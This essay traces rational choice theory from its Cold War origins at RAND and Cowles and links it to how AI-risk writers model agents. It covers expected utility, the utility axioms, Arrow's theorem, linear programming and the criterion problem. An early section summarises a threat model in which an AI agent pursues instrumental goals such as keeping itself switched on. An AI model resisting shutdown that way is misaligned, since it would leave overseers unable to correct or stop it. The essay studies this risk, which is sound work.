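# Cold War Rational Choice Theory and the Agent Models of AI Risk

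## The rational agent and its Cold War setting

Rational choice theory is a family of theories that define rational action as consistently choosing the best available option, given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. Some of its ideas date from the eighteenth century, but the mathematical form that economists, statisticians and computer scientists use today was developed mostly between the 1940s and the 1960s. Much of this work was done in the United States, and the armed forces paid for much of it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted the same mathematics to specify what an intelligent machine should do. Writers who fear that such machines may escape human control have used it to predict what the machines would do.

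### The agent

An agent, in this literature, is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person or a delivery robot. A rational agent has beliefs about what its actions would lead to, a ranking of those outcomes from worst to best, and a rule for choosing an action based on both. In the section *One-Off Decisions* of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth assume that the agent knows which actions it can carry out, that each action has a known set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and that numbers attached to the outcomes express the agent's preferences. They conclude that a rational agent with a single step to take should choose the action with the highest "expected utility", a kind of average explained below.

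The textbook's *References and Further Reading* credits this theory to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and its later development to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes Savage's version as the de facto theory of rationality in AI and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. Neighbouring fields use much the same structure under other names. A control engineer designs a controller to minimise a cost, a statistician looks for the procedure with the smallest loss, and an economist models a consumer as maximising utility. The quantity that an optimisation method maximises or minimises is generally called the objective function.

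Arguments about AI risk start from a similar agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They treat planning as an optimisation problem, in which the agent searches a vast number of possible strategies for the one that best serves its goal. They allow that agency comes in degrees and that in practice an agent can settle for a plan that is good enough. Their main worry is instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal and which an agent can pursue without malice. The standard example is staying switched on, since a machine cannot achieve its goals while it is off.

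Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, have traditionally assumed that advanced systems will act *as if* they maximise expected utility. This assumption describes how a system behaves and leaves open what goes on inside it. For example, a lookup table that lists the right move for every position in noughts and crosses can play exactly as a perfect maximiser would, even though it contains no probabilities or utilities.

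### An umbrella in numbers

A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The example and its figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Decision theorists divide the problem into acts, states and outcomes. Her possible acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it. States are the things outside her control that affect the result, here rain or no rain. An act and a state together produce an outcome, so she ends up dry but carrying an umbrella, wet, or dry with her hands free.

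A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is. In this case it stands for the walker's own degree of belief, and she puts rain at 0.6. A utility is a number for how much she prefers an outcome, higher for better, and her utility function is the whole assignment of such numbers to outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

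EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Five beats four, and she takes the umbrella.

Now suppose her utilities are 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet. Her order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it at home. Her choice changes because the spacing between the utilities has changed. Carrying an umbrella was halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and is now only a third of the way up, so she will accept a higher risk of rain to avoid carrying it.

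If the probability of rain is *p*, leaving the umbrella is worth 10(1 − *p*) on the first set of utilities, which equals the 5 she gets from taking it when *p* is one half. On the second set, leaving it is worth 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*), which equals the 4 she gets from taking it when *p* is two thirds. She takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above the threshold and leaves it when the chance is below. At 60 per cent, she therefore takes it on the first set and leaves it on the second. Her choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility as well as on the order in which she ranks them.

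The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, so these numbers do not have to measure money or pleasure. It adds that the preferences need not be selfish, so someone who would rather give to charity than dine out also has a utility function.

The argument for using a weighted average that did most for the theory's standing starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of such axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Results of this type are called representation theorems.

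The theory in this form is normative, meaning that it is about how one ought to choose. As a descriptive theory, an account of how people do choose, expected utility fails in many real situations, but this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. A second article under the same heading, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), covers the theory's rivals. It still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns the means to an end that one takes as given, but it lists four serious challenges, including goods that are hard to compare on one scale and beliefs too vague for an exact probability.

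Once the umbrella table exists, the rest is an algorithm, a fixed sequence of steps that leads to an answer without further thought about the subject. A clerk who knew nothing about rain could multiply, add, compare the totals and pick the larger. Optimising is work of this kind. It means finding the option that scores best on a measure when somebody has already supplied the measure and the options.

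Judgment is the ability to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case, and which aims matter in it. Somebody had to judge that getting wet and carrying things were what mattered about this walk, that drizzle and a cloudburst could share a column, and that the forecast justified a probability of 0.6. The walker may also remember that a friend is coming along without a coat, which the table leaves out. Adding the friend to the table would take another judgment, that the friend belongs there. According to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht makes the general point in his recent book that human choices, beneath all the layers of computation, determine what any optimisation problem is.

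### The institutions

*The Irrational Decision* (Recht, 2026) traces these mathematical methods to research during the Second World War, when British and American commanders brought in scientists to help plan military operations. Physicists and mathematicians studied the records of past actions and advised on how to use the ships, aircraft and radar already in hand, such as how large a convoy should be. This work was called operations research.

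As the war ended, some people in and around the US government wanted to keep such scientists in military work. The Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company of Santa Monica, California, a contract for Project RAND, a contraction of "research and development". INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, dates the project to December 1945. RAND's *Our History* gives 1946, the date of the contract. General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Air Forces provided an initial $10 million, according to California Curated's *Beyond the Beach*, a popular account. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Air Force was its only client at the start, according to RAND.

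RAND's early mathematicians and engineers wanted what RAND called "a science of war". Their characteristic method was systems analysis, which compares courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. It could address which bombers to build, whereas wartime analysts had mostly studied how to use a given bomber. INFORMS describes its purpose as giving decision-makers information that would sharpen their intuition and judgment.

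RAND was one of several centres. The Cowles Commission, a research group that the businessman Alfred Cowles founded in 1932, spent the 1940s at the University of Chicago and specialised in mathematical economics. Its economists worked under contracts from RAND and from the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science-funding agency, created in 1946. That office also paid for work on games and optimisation at Princeton. In the Pentagon, the Air Force ran Project SCOOP, where George Dantzig and others developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when both the goal and the limits on resources can be written as simple sums. The project also produced the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving such problems.

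RAND's first big systems analysis, a study of strategic bombing under Edwin Paxson, needed more computing power than anyone there had. INFORMS cites the study as one reason RAND then built a computer in its Santa Monica basement. The computer was named JOHNNIAC after von Neumann, whose design it followed. It was not fully operational until the first half of 1953, although a RAND timeline lists it under 1948. The bombing study was also part of why the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of solving a long chain of decisions one stage at a time.

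A fairly small number of people recur in this history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote the founding book of game theory (the mathematics of choice when the result depends on what others choose), and both consulted for RAND. Dantzig moved there from the Pentagon in 1952, and RAND was the world's centre for linear programming for the next ten years. The economist Kenneth Arrow worked at both Cowles and RAND. Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training, attended the Cowles seminars in Chicago and later joined Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw at RAND in programming computers to simulate human thinking, with chess as one of the early tests. This was some of the first AI research, and it took place in the same building as the research on bombers and air bases.

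Historians call all this "Cold War rationality". The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, home of a working group on the subject, describes it as a loose conglomerate that included game theory, nuclear strategy, operations research, decision theory and experimental social psychology. "Loose" seems right, since these fields had different problems and often different mathematics. According to the Institute, they shared lavish funding, new institutions that spanned university, military and industry, a circuit of select summer schools and conferences, and a sense of urgency from the threat of annihilation.

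### Dates, 1928 to 1965

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Von Neumann proves the minimax theorem, the first general result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. |
| 1944 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern publish *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. |
| 1947 | Dantzig devises the simplex method while working for the Air Force. |
| 1948 | RAND separates from Douglas Aircraft. |
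| 1950 | Paxson's team reports on strategic bombing. |
| 1953 | JOHNNIAC comes into full operation, and RAND issues its first report on dynamic programming. |
| 1954 | Savage publishes *The Foundations of Statistics*, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. |
| 1955 | Simon publishes a model of choice for agents with limited knowledge and computing power. |
| 1957 | RAND's own timeline places its first successful AI program in this year. |
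| 1961 | Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, publishes an experiment in choice that counts against Savage's axioms. |
| 1963 | The first scholarly book on AI appears; six of its 20 chapters began as RAND reports. |
| 1965 | The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus writes *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, an attack on the young field, for RAND itself. |

### The question

Historians, especially in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), argue that this tradition replaced judgment with rules that any person or machine could follow mechanically. Critics say that thinking about AI risk adopted this rule-based idea of rationality. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on aligning AI with human values relies on rational choice theory and expected utility, mostly without researchers realizing it.

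## Utility as a ranking of outcomes on one scale

The walker's decision about her umbrella depended on the spacing between her utilities, and those numbers were given in advance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's choices among gambles, provided that the choices are consistent in a few specified ways.

### Why games needed numbers

At the time, economists were trying to do without numerical utility. A shopper's purchases show that she prefers tea to coffee but not by how much, and the order alone was enough for a theory of demand. Numbers are ordinal if they express only an order, and cardinal if the gaps between them also mean something. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that economists of the 1930s and 1940s rebuilt their subject on preferences and seemed to have got rid of utility for good, but von Neumann and Morgenstern revived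 it almost immediately. Kenneth Arrow, a graduate student at Columbia in those years, told Kelly (1987), in *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*, that whenever he saw a U for a utility function he translated it into a preference ordering.

In a game with chance moves, such as the deal in a card game, a player needs more than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose she can settle for a certain draw or try a line of play that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. Knowing that she prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing does not tell her which to choose. She also has to know whether a draw is worth more or less to her than a 60 per cent chance of winning. Chance also enters when players randomise on purpose, as a poker player does when she bluffs unpredictably. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 uses average payoffs from this kind of play, and those averages are meaningful only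 if the sizes of the gaps between payoffs are meaningful too.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern describe their attitude to utility as "mainly opportunistic". Their working assumption is that everyone in the economy wants money and that money and utility are the same thing. This gives the theorist a quantity to average, but it poorly describes a player who needs $100 for tonight's rent and has much less use for the next $100. They tell critics who think economics lacks the measurements for serious mathematics that physicists measured heat precisely only after they had a mathematical theory of it. They treat utility in the same order, first assuming that people compare gambles consistently and then deriving the scale from that assumption. The full proof is in an appendix to the second edition of 1947.

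### The axioms

The theory is about lotteries. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Y gives X with probability *p* and Y otherwise, where X and Y can be outcomes or further lotteries. X ≽ Y means that the person finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means that she prefers X to Y, and X ∼ Y means that she is indifferent between them. Textbooks now usually list four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
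|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons line up in a single order. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as the one in the middle. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then Y ∼ *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for some *p* between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. | X ≽ Y exactly when *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≽ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* above 0 |

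The continuity axiom rules out outcomes that are infinitely good or infinitely bad. If someone prefers two dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death, the axiom requires that some risk of death be small enough to accept for the extra dollar. People take such risks when they cross a busy road to buy cheaper coffee, even though the trade sounds monstrous.

Averaging utilities requires the independence axiom, which is missing from von Neumann and Morgenstern's list. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* explains how von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axiom without stating it. They applied their mixing operation to classes of equally good lotteries rather than to individual lotteries. This makes sense only if replacing one lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is, which is already a form of independence.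 They compared the operation to adding masses, where replacing an object with another of the same mass leaves the total unchanged. Experiments had established this for masses, but nobody had established the equivalent for preferences.

Readers were confused for several years. Norman Dalkey explained the matter in 1949, but hardly anyone noticed. Arrow remembered learning about the condition from discussions "in the corridors of Rand", including Dalkey's. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and Bleichrodt, Wakker and Moscati argue that Nash had found it on his own. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

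The usual defence of the independence axiom is that only one branch of a lottery can occur. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but a person who will win either a left shoe or a right shoe won't get both, so neither prize should affect the value of the other. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would. Savage thought he should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. The principle is hard to fault in this example, but Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg found choices that violate it. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the applied methods built on expected utility can be justified only if independence can.

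### The theorem and the scale

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M.

The converse also holds, since anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

To build the scale, take the best outcome, A, and the worst, C, and set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. These two numbers are arbitrary. For any outcome B in between, offer the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble on A or C, and vary the chance of A until she is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. If she is indifferent when the chance of A is 70 per cent, then

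*u*(B) = 0.7 × *u*(A) + 0.3 × *u*(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Suppose she is now offered an even chance of B or C. By independence, she can replace B with the gamble she finds equally good, which turns the offer into a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. The same steps reduce any lottery to some chance of A and otherwise C. That chance of A is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery for which it is higher. She would therefore choose a 40 per cent chance of A and otherwise C over the even chance of B or C.

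Replacing *u* with 10 + 20*u* makes A worth 30, B worth 24 and C worth 10. The 70 per cent gamble is now worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, still equal to B. The even chance of B or C is worth 17 and the 40 per cent chance of A is worth 18, so she chooses as before. This holds in general, because the average of 10 + 20*u* is always 10 plus 20 times the average of *u*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, with different zeros and different-sized degrees. B is seven-tenths of the way from C to A on either utility scale, but the ratio between two utilities changes with the zero, so it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another.

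The scale is cardinal in the sense that changing the spacing between utilities can change a choice, as with the umbrella, even when their order stays the same. For example, squaring the utilities lowers B to 0.49 but leaves the 70 per cent gamble at 0.7, so the gamble is now preferred.

### What does not follow

The theorem does not imply that the person calculates anything. She could satisfy the axioms out of habit or by luck, and the lookup table for noughts and crosses satisfies them without calculating.

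The theorem also does not make utility a cause of choice. It derives the numbers from her preferences, so saying that she chose B because it had more utility only repeats that she preferred it. Mainstream economists have mostly been content with this. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) report that these economists are reluctant to let cardinal utility into economic theory, and quote a standard textbook that describes such functions as "simply convenient choices for a utility representation". They connect this reluctance with the view that choices are economists' main data. Someone who thinks that a utility function describes a real drive inside a person or a machine needs evidence about how that person or machine works internally, which the theorem does not provide.

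The utility axioms also do not require any particular goals. A collector who wants as many spoons as possible can satisfy them, and so can a doctor who wants to save lives. *Nuclear Rationality* (Snow, 2025), a polemical essay on game theory and American politics, treats the assumption that everyone wants money as a tenet of a bleak view of human beings. That is a fair complaint about some uses of game theory, but the assumption is not one of the utility axioms.

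The axioms also leave open what counts as an outcome. A man who chooses an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday looks inconsistent, unless a second apple in two days counts as a different outcome from the first. With fine enough descriptions, almost any behaviour satisfies the axioms. For them to rule anything out, someone has to judge which differences between outcomes matter.

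Finally, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. If Ann gives a new park utility 1 and a new library 0, and Ben gives the library 1 and the park 0, both options total 1. Replacing each of Ann's utilities *u* with 10 + 20*u* changes none of her choices, but the park then totals 30 and the library 11. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale.

### Money pumps and incomparable options

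The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Cairo to Athens, and she holds a ticket to Cairo. A dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket to Berlin if she adds a dollar, and she accepts. She then pays a second dollar to exchange Berlin for Athens, and a third to exchange Athens for Cairo. She now has the ticket she started with and three dollars less, although she preferred each new ticket to the one she gave up, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

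A traveller who knows what is coming can do better. She can see that she would trade an Athens ticket for Cairo, so accepting Athens means ending up in Cairo. She prefers Berlin to Cairo, so she stops at Berlin, having paid one dollar. Defenders of the argument have devised sequences of offers that work on travellers with foresight too, but these require further assumptions about how the travellers plan. The argument shows that circular preferences are a liability for someone who acts on them one trade at a time. It is weaker as a proof that they are irrational in themselves, since a person who never meets such a dealer loses nothing.

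Savage defended independence with a similar argument. According to Fishburn and Wakker, he first persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson in 1950 with a "book-making" argument, in which a person accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Samuelson later found the point about mutually exclusive branches more convincing.

Completeness is harder to defend. Consider someone who is choosing between a career as a nurse and a career as a cellist, and thinks neither is better. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $500 a year for nursing would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. She therefore neither prefers one career nor finds them equally good, which the axiom rules out, yet it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

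One reply is that she will have to take one of the jobs, and her choice will show which she prefers. But people can choose without having a preference, for instance by tossing a coin. Another reply is that she is open to a money pump. She might trade nursing with the extra $500 for the cello, and later trade the cello for nursing without the $500, because she has no preference against either trade. She would then have a worse option than the one she started with. She can avoid this without ranking the two careers if she remembers the options she has given up and refuses any option worse than one of them.

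Theorists can drop the completeness axiom, as Robert Aumann did in a utility theory published in 1962, but they then lose the single scale. They commonly replace it with a set of utility functions and count one option as better than another only when every function in the set ranks it higher.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014) argues for giving AI systems utility functions, partly because it holds that incomplete or intransitive preferences do not support the choice of a most preferred outcome. This claim is too strong for incomplete preferences. The would-be nurse would still have a clear favourite if she were also offered a third job that she liked better than both. Where she has no favourite, she can at least rule out any job she likes less than another on offer.

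### Arrow and the Soviet Union

RAND researchers were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Snow's account, RAND assigned Arrow, a summer intern in 1948, to write down a utility function for the Soviet Union so that American planners could predict its moves.

Arrow's own account to Kelly is less dramatic. The statistician Abraham Girshick had invited Arrow for the summer, and he found the halls full of people working on game theory. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher on the staff, told him he was disturbed by the use of utilities as payoffs in these games. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utility from an individual's preferences, but the Soviet Union and the United States were not individuals, so Helmer wondered what their utility functions could mean. Arrow answered that economists had already dealt with this. Abram Bergson had proposed a social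 welfare function, which combines the utilities of all the members of a society into one number for the whole society. Helmer asked him to write up how this settled the question. "That summer, 1948, was the year I took off," Arrow says in the IMF's *Path Breaker* (2014).

Arrow wrote the exposition in terms of preference orderings because he thought of utilities as merely ways of representing orderings. He then had to combine many people's rankings into one. The natural method was majority voting between pairs of options, but he already knew that it could fail. In an abandoned thesis, he had looked at shareholders voting on a firm's investments and found that the majority's preferences formed a cycle, which he dismissed at the time as a nuisance.

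Snow gives an example with three voters and three policies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | cold war | disarmament | hot war |
| Bob | disarmament | hot war | cold war |
| Charlie | hot war | cold war | disarmament |

Alice and Charlie prefer cold war to disarmament, Alice and Bob prefer disarmament to hot war, and Bob and Charlie prefer hot war to cold war. Each voter's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a circle, like the traveller's preferences among her tickets.

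Arrow assumed that he only had to be more ingenious, and tried other rules. One was to give points for each place in a voter's ranking and add them up, a common practice in clubs. This method always produces an order, but the order of two options can change even when no voter changes their mind about those two. Suppose three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A first place earns two points, a second place one, and a third place none, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters who prefer B now move C to the bottom, A beats B by 8 to 7.

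After some weeks of this he had a proof that no rule would do. In the form that is now usual, the theorem concerns any group of two or more people ranking three or more options, and any rule that turns their rankings into a group ranking. The rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
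- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's whatever the others think.

Arrow had at first required a stronger condition than the last one, under which nobody could decide even a single pair of options alone. He expected to find a rule that let different people decide different pairs, but discovered that transitivity extends a person's power over one pair to every pair. Suppose that whenever Ann prefers X to Y, the group does too. Take a case where Ann ranks X above Y above Z, and everyone else ranks Y above Z and puts X wherever they like. The group prefers X to Y because Ann does, and Y to Z because everyone does, so by transitivity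 it prefers X to Z. The others may all have ranked Z above X. Since only the individual rankings of X and Z may affect the group's ranking of that pair, the group must prefer X to Z whenever Ann does. Similar steps extend her power to every pair. The rest of the proof shows that someone must have this power over at least one pair.

Arrow first called the result an impossibility theorem. Tjalling Koopmans, his superior at Cowles, thought the name too pessimistic, and Arrow changed "impossibility" to "possibility". The theorem became Arrow's doctoral dissertation and the central result of his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

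So Bergson's function did not settle Helmer's question. Under the theorem, no general method short of dictatorship can derive a nation's preferences from its citizens' rankings and guarantee that those preferences will be consistent. An analyst can still write down payoffs for "the Soviet Union", but they will describe its leaders' aims or the analyst's guess at them. An absolute dictatorship is easier to model because the group ranking is the dictator's own.

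Groups can still act consistently in some cases. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* quotes Arrow as saying, "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." Majority voting works well if the options lie along a line, such as left to right, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite point. Arrow worked this out at Cowles, then found that Duncan Black had just published it. Members of a small committee may agree on how their options are arranged along such a line, but that is a lot to expect of all humanity on every question.

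Another way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow later accepted that the theorem doesn't cover methods in which voters score the options. According to the American Institute for Economic Research, his former student John Harsanyi proved that a social welfare function can be built by adding up weighted versions of individual ones. The difficulty is agreeing on the weights. Ann's and Ben's choices about the park and the library are consistent with any weights, so someone has to decide how much a gain for Ann counts against a loss for Ben. With the weights fixed, humanity would have a utility function and could be treated as a single agent, but different weights would give it different goals.

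## Operations research, nuclear strategy and the choice of what to optimise

Military planners had to decide what to buy and where to send it, whatever Arrow's theorem implied about national goals. The mathematicians who advised them wrote down a goal directly and looked for the cheapest way to reach it.

### The diet problem

Before 1947, planners mostly worked without a stated goal. Dantzig, in *Linear Programming*, explains why with the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to do it, so nobody could compare them all. Planners relied instead on ground rules issued by a leader with "mature judgment". Dantzig decided to replace the ground rules in Air Force planning with an explicit objective function. A friend suggested testing his simplex method on a problem that had come from the Army, which wanted a cheap but adequate diet for soldiers.

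The economist George Stigler had already worked on this. Stigler (1945), in *The Cost of Subsistence*, looked for the minimum cost of the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins that nutritionists considered adequate. He had retail prices for 77 foods and recommended amounts of nine nutrients, counting calories as one. The problem is to choose quantities *x*₁ to *x*₇₇ that

minimise (price of food 1 × *x*₁) + … + (price of food 77 × *x*₇₇)

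while satisfying a constraint for each nutrient,

(amount in food 1 × *x*₁) + … + (amount in food 77 × *x*₇₇) ≥ the amount required,

with no quantity below zero. The problem is "linear" because doubling the quantity of a food doubles both its cost and its nutrients. Stigler knew of no direct method for solving it. He eliminated foods by comparing them with mixtures of other foods, and reached a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

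The simplex method is easiest to follow with two foods. Suppose a portion of flour costs 2 cents and supplies 3 units of energy and 1 of protein, while a portion of beans costs 3 cents and supplies 2 units of energy and 4 of protein. The eater needs 12 units of energy and 14 of protein. Flour alone would take 14 portions and cost 28 cents. Beans alone would take 6 portions and cost 18 cents. Two portions of flour and three of beans meet both requirements exactly, for 13 cents. On a graph with flour along one axis and beans along the other, the adequate diets fill a region with straight edges, and these three diets are its corners. Because the requirements and the cost are both linear, one of the corners is always a cheapest diet. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until no neighbour is cheaper.

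In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tried the method on Stigler's data. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that the calculation took nine clerks with desk calculators about 120 person-days. The cheapest diet cost $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's, and replaced the evaporated milk with beef liver.

Stigler wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025). Dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive as his because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler deliberately left these out to separate the cost of nutrition from the cost of everything else people want from food.

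In the early 1950s, after Dantzig had moved to RAND, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he tried to plan his diet by computer. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and had the computer maximise the feeling of fullness, which he measured by the weight of the food minus its water. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He decided that vinegar was not a food, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because, as his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next menus called for two pounds of bran and then two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne took the good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet she devised, and he lost 22 pounds.

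The computer had solved each problem correctly. Dantzig's measure of fullness was wrong, and he found the missing constraints one at a time because he could see that the menus were absurd. Conversable Economist concludes that computers, and now AI, solve a problem as stated, and warns that errors can be much harder to spot than Dantzig's were.

### How a linear program resembles a game

In October 1947, Dantzig went to Princeton to ask von Neumann how to solve linear programs. Von Neumann told him to get to the point, then lectured him for an hour and a half on their mathematics. Von Neumann had just finished his book on games with Morgenstern, and he conjectured that linear programming and game theory were equivalent.

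Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. For the eater of flour and beans, the dual is the problem of a merchant who sells the eater pure energy and pure protein and wants to charge as much as possible. The nutrients in a portion of either food must not cost more than the food does, or the eater will buy the food. The best price is half a cent a unit for both nutrients. At that price, the nutrients in a portion of flour cost 2 cents and those in a portion of beans cost 3 cents, the same as the foods themselves. The eater needs 26 units in all, so the merchant takes in 13 cents, which is also the cost of the cheapest diet. The two answers always agree when both problems can be satisfied, a result called the duality theorem.

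A two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has the same structure. Suppose an attacker can bomb one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and a defender can protect only one of them. An attack on a protected target gains nothing. If the attacker bombs the valuable target with probability *p*, the average gain is 1 − *p* when the defender protects that target and 3*p* when the defender protects the other. The attacker wants the largest number *v* that is no greater than either, so the problem is to

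maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ 1 − *p*, *v* ≤ 3*p* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1.

This is a linear program. Its solution is *p* = 1/4, which guarantees the attacker an average of 3/4. The dual is the defender's problem of keeping that average as low as possible. Its solution is to protect the valuable target three-quarters of the time, which holds the attacker to 3/4. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the average the attacker can guarantee equals the limit the defender can impose in every such game.

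Turning a linear program into a game is harder. Dantzig published a construction in 1951, but he noted that in one case the solution of the game does not show whether the linear program has an optimum. Adler (2010) closed this gap in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games*. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) shows that the gap was more serious than it looked, because the assumption Dantzig needed to avoid this case is already strong enough to prove the duality theorem without any game.

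A practical problem need not be linear. When Dantzig presented his method to a meeting of economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. Von Neumann answered for Dantzig that people should use the method if their application satisfied its axioms, and not otherwise.

### Systems analysis and the criterion problem

RAND's systems analysts reasoned in the same way. In its study of strategic bombing, Paxson's team looked for the cheapest combination of bombers, bases and bombs that would do a given amount of damage to the Soviet Union. By the usual account, its 1950 report favoured a large fleet of cheap turboprop bombers, even though Soviet defences would shoot many of them down. Air Force leaders, many of them pilots, wanted fast jets. They objected that the calculation included the cost of the aircraft but not the lives of the crews, and they rejected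 the recommendation.

Some people at RAND had foreseen such difficulties. Watts's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a study for the CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, describes an early effort at RAND to quantify "military worth". The mathematician Warren Weaver, who had worked on the idea during the war, understood it as the largest excess of return over cost. This left open what counted as a return, and in 1948 RAND set up an economics department under Charles Hitch, partly to help with such questions.

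Whether the wartime bombing of Germany succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith judged it a failure because German war production fell only very late. According to the CSBA study, the bombing also forced Germany to put a third of its war effort into air defence. In the five months before the Normandy landings, 2,262 German fighter pilots died, out of a force that averaged 2,283. On the day of the landings, the Allies flew more than 14,700 sorties in support, while the Germans flew barely 100 over northern France. If the purpose was to win control of the air before the invasion, the campaign succeeded, even though it did not cut production quickly.

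Hitch called the choice of such a measure the criterion problem. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch 1953), he complained that analysts usually "solved" it by assuming the first plausible payoff function that came to mind. If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or let a commander do so. His RAND colleague Roland McKean developed the point in a lecture that April. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean 1953) argues that a criterion is only a stand-in for what one really wants to maximise. A firm wants profits but cannot trace every effect a delivery system has on them, so it may look for the cheapest way to deliver parts within 48 hours. That method might raise the cost of delivering everything else.

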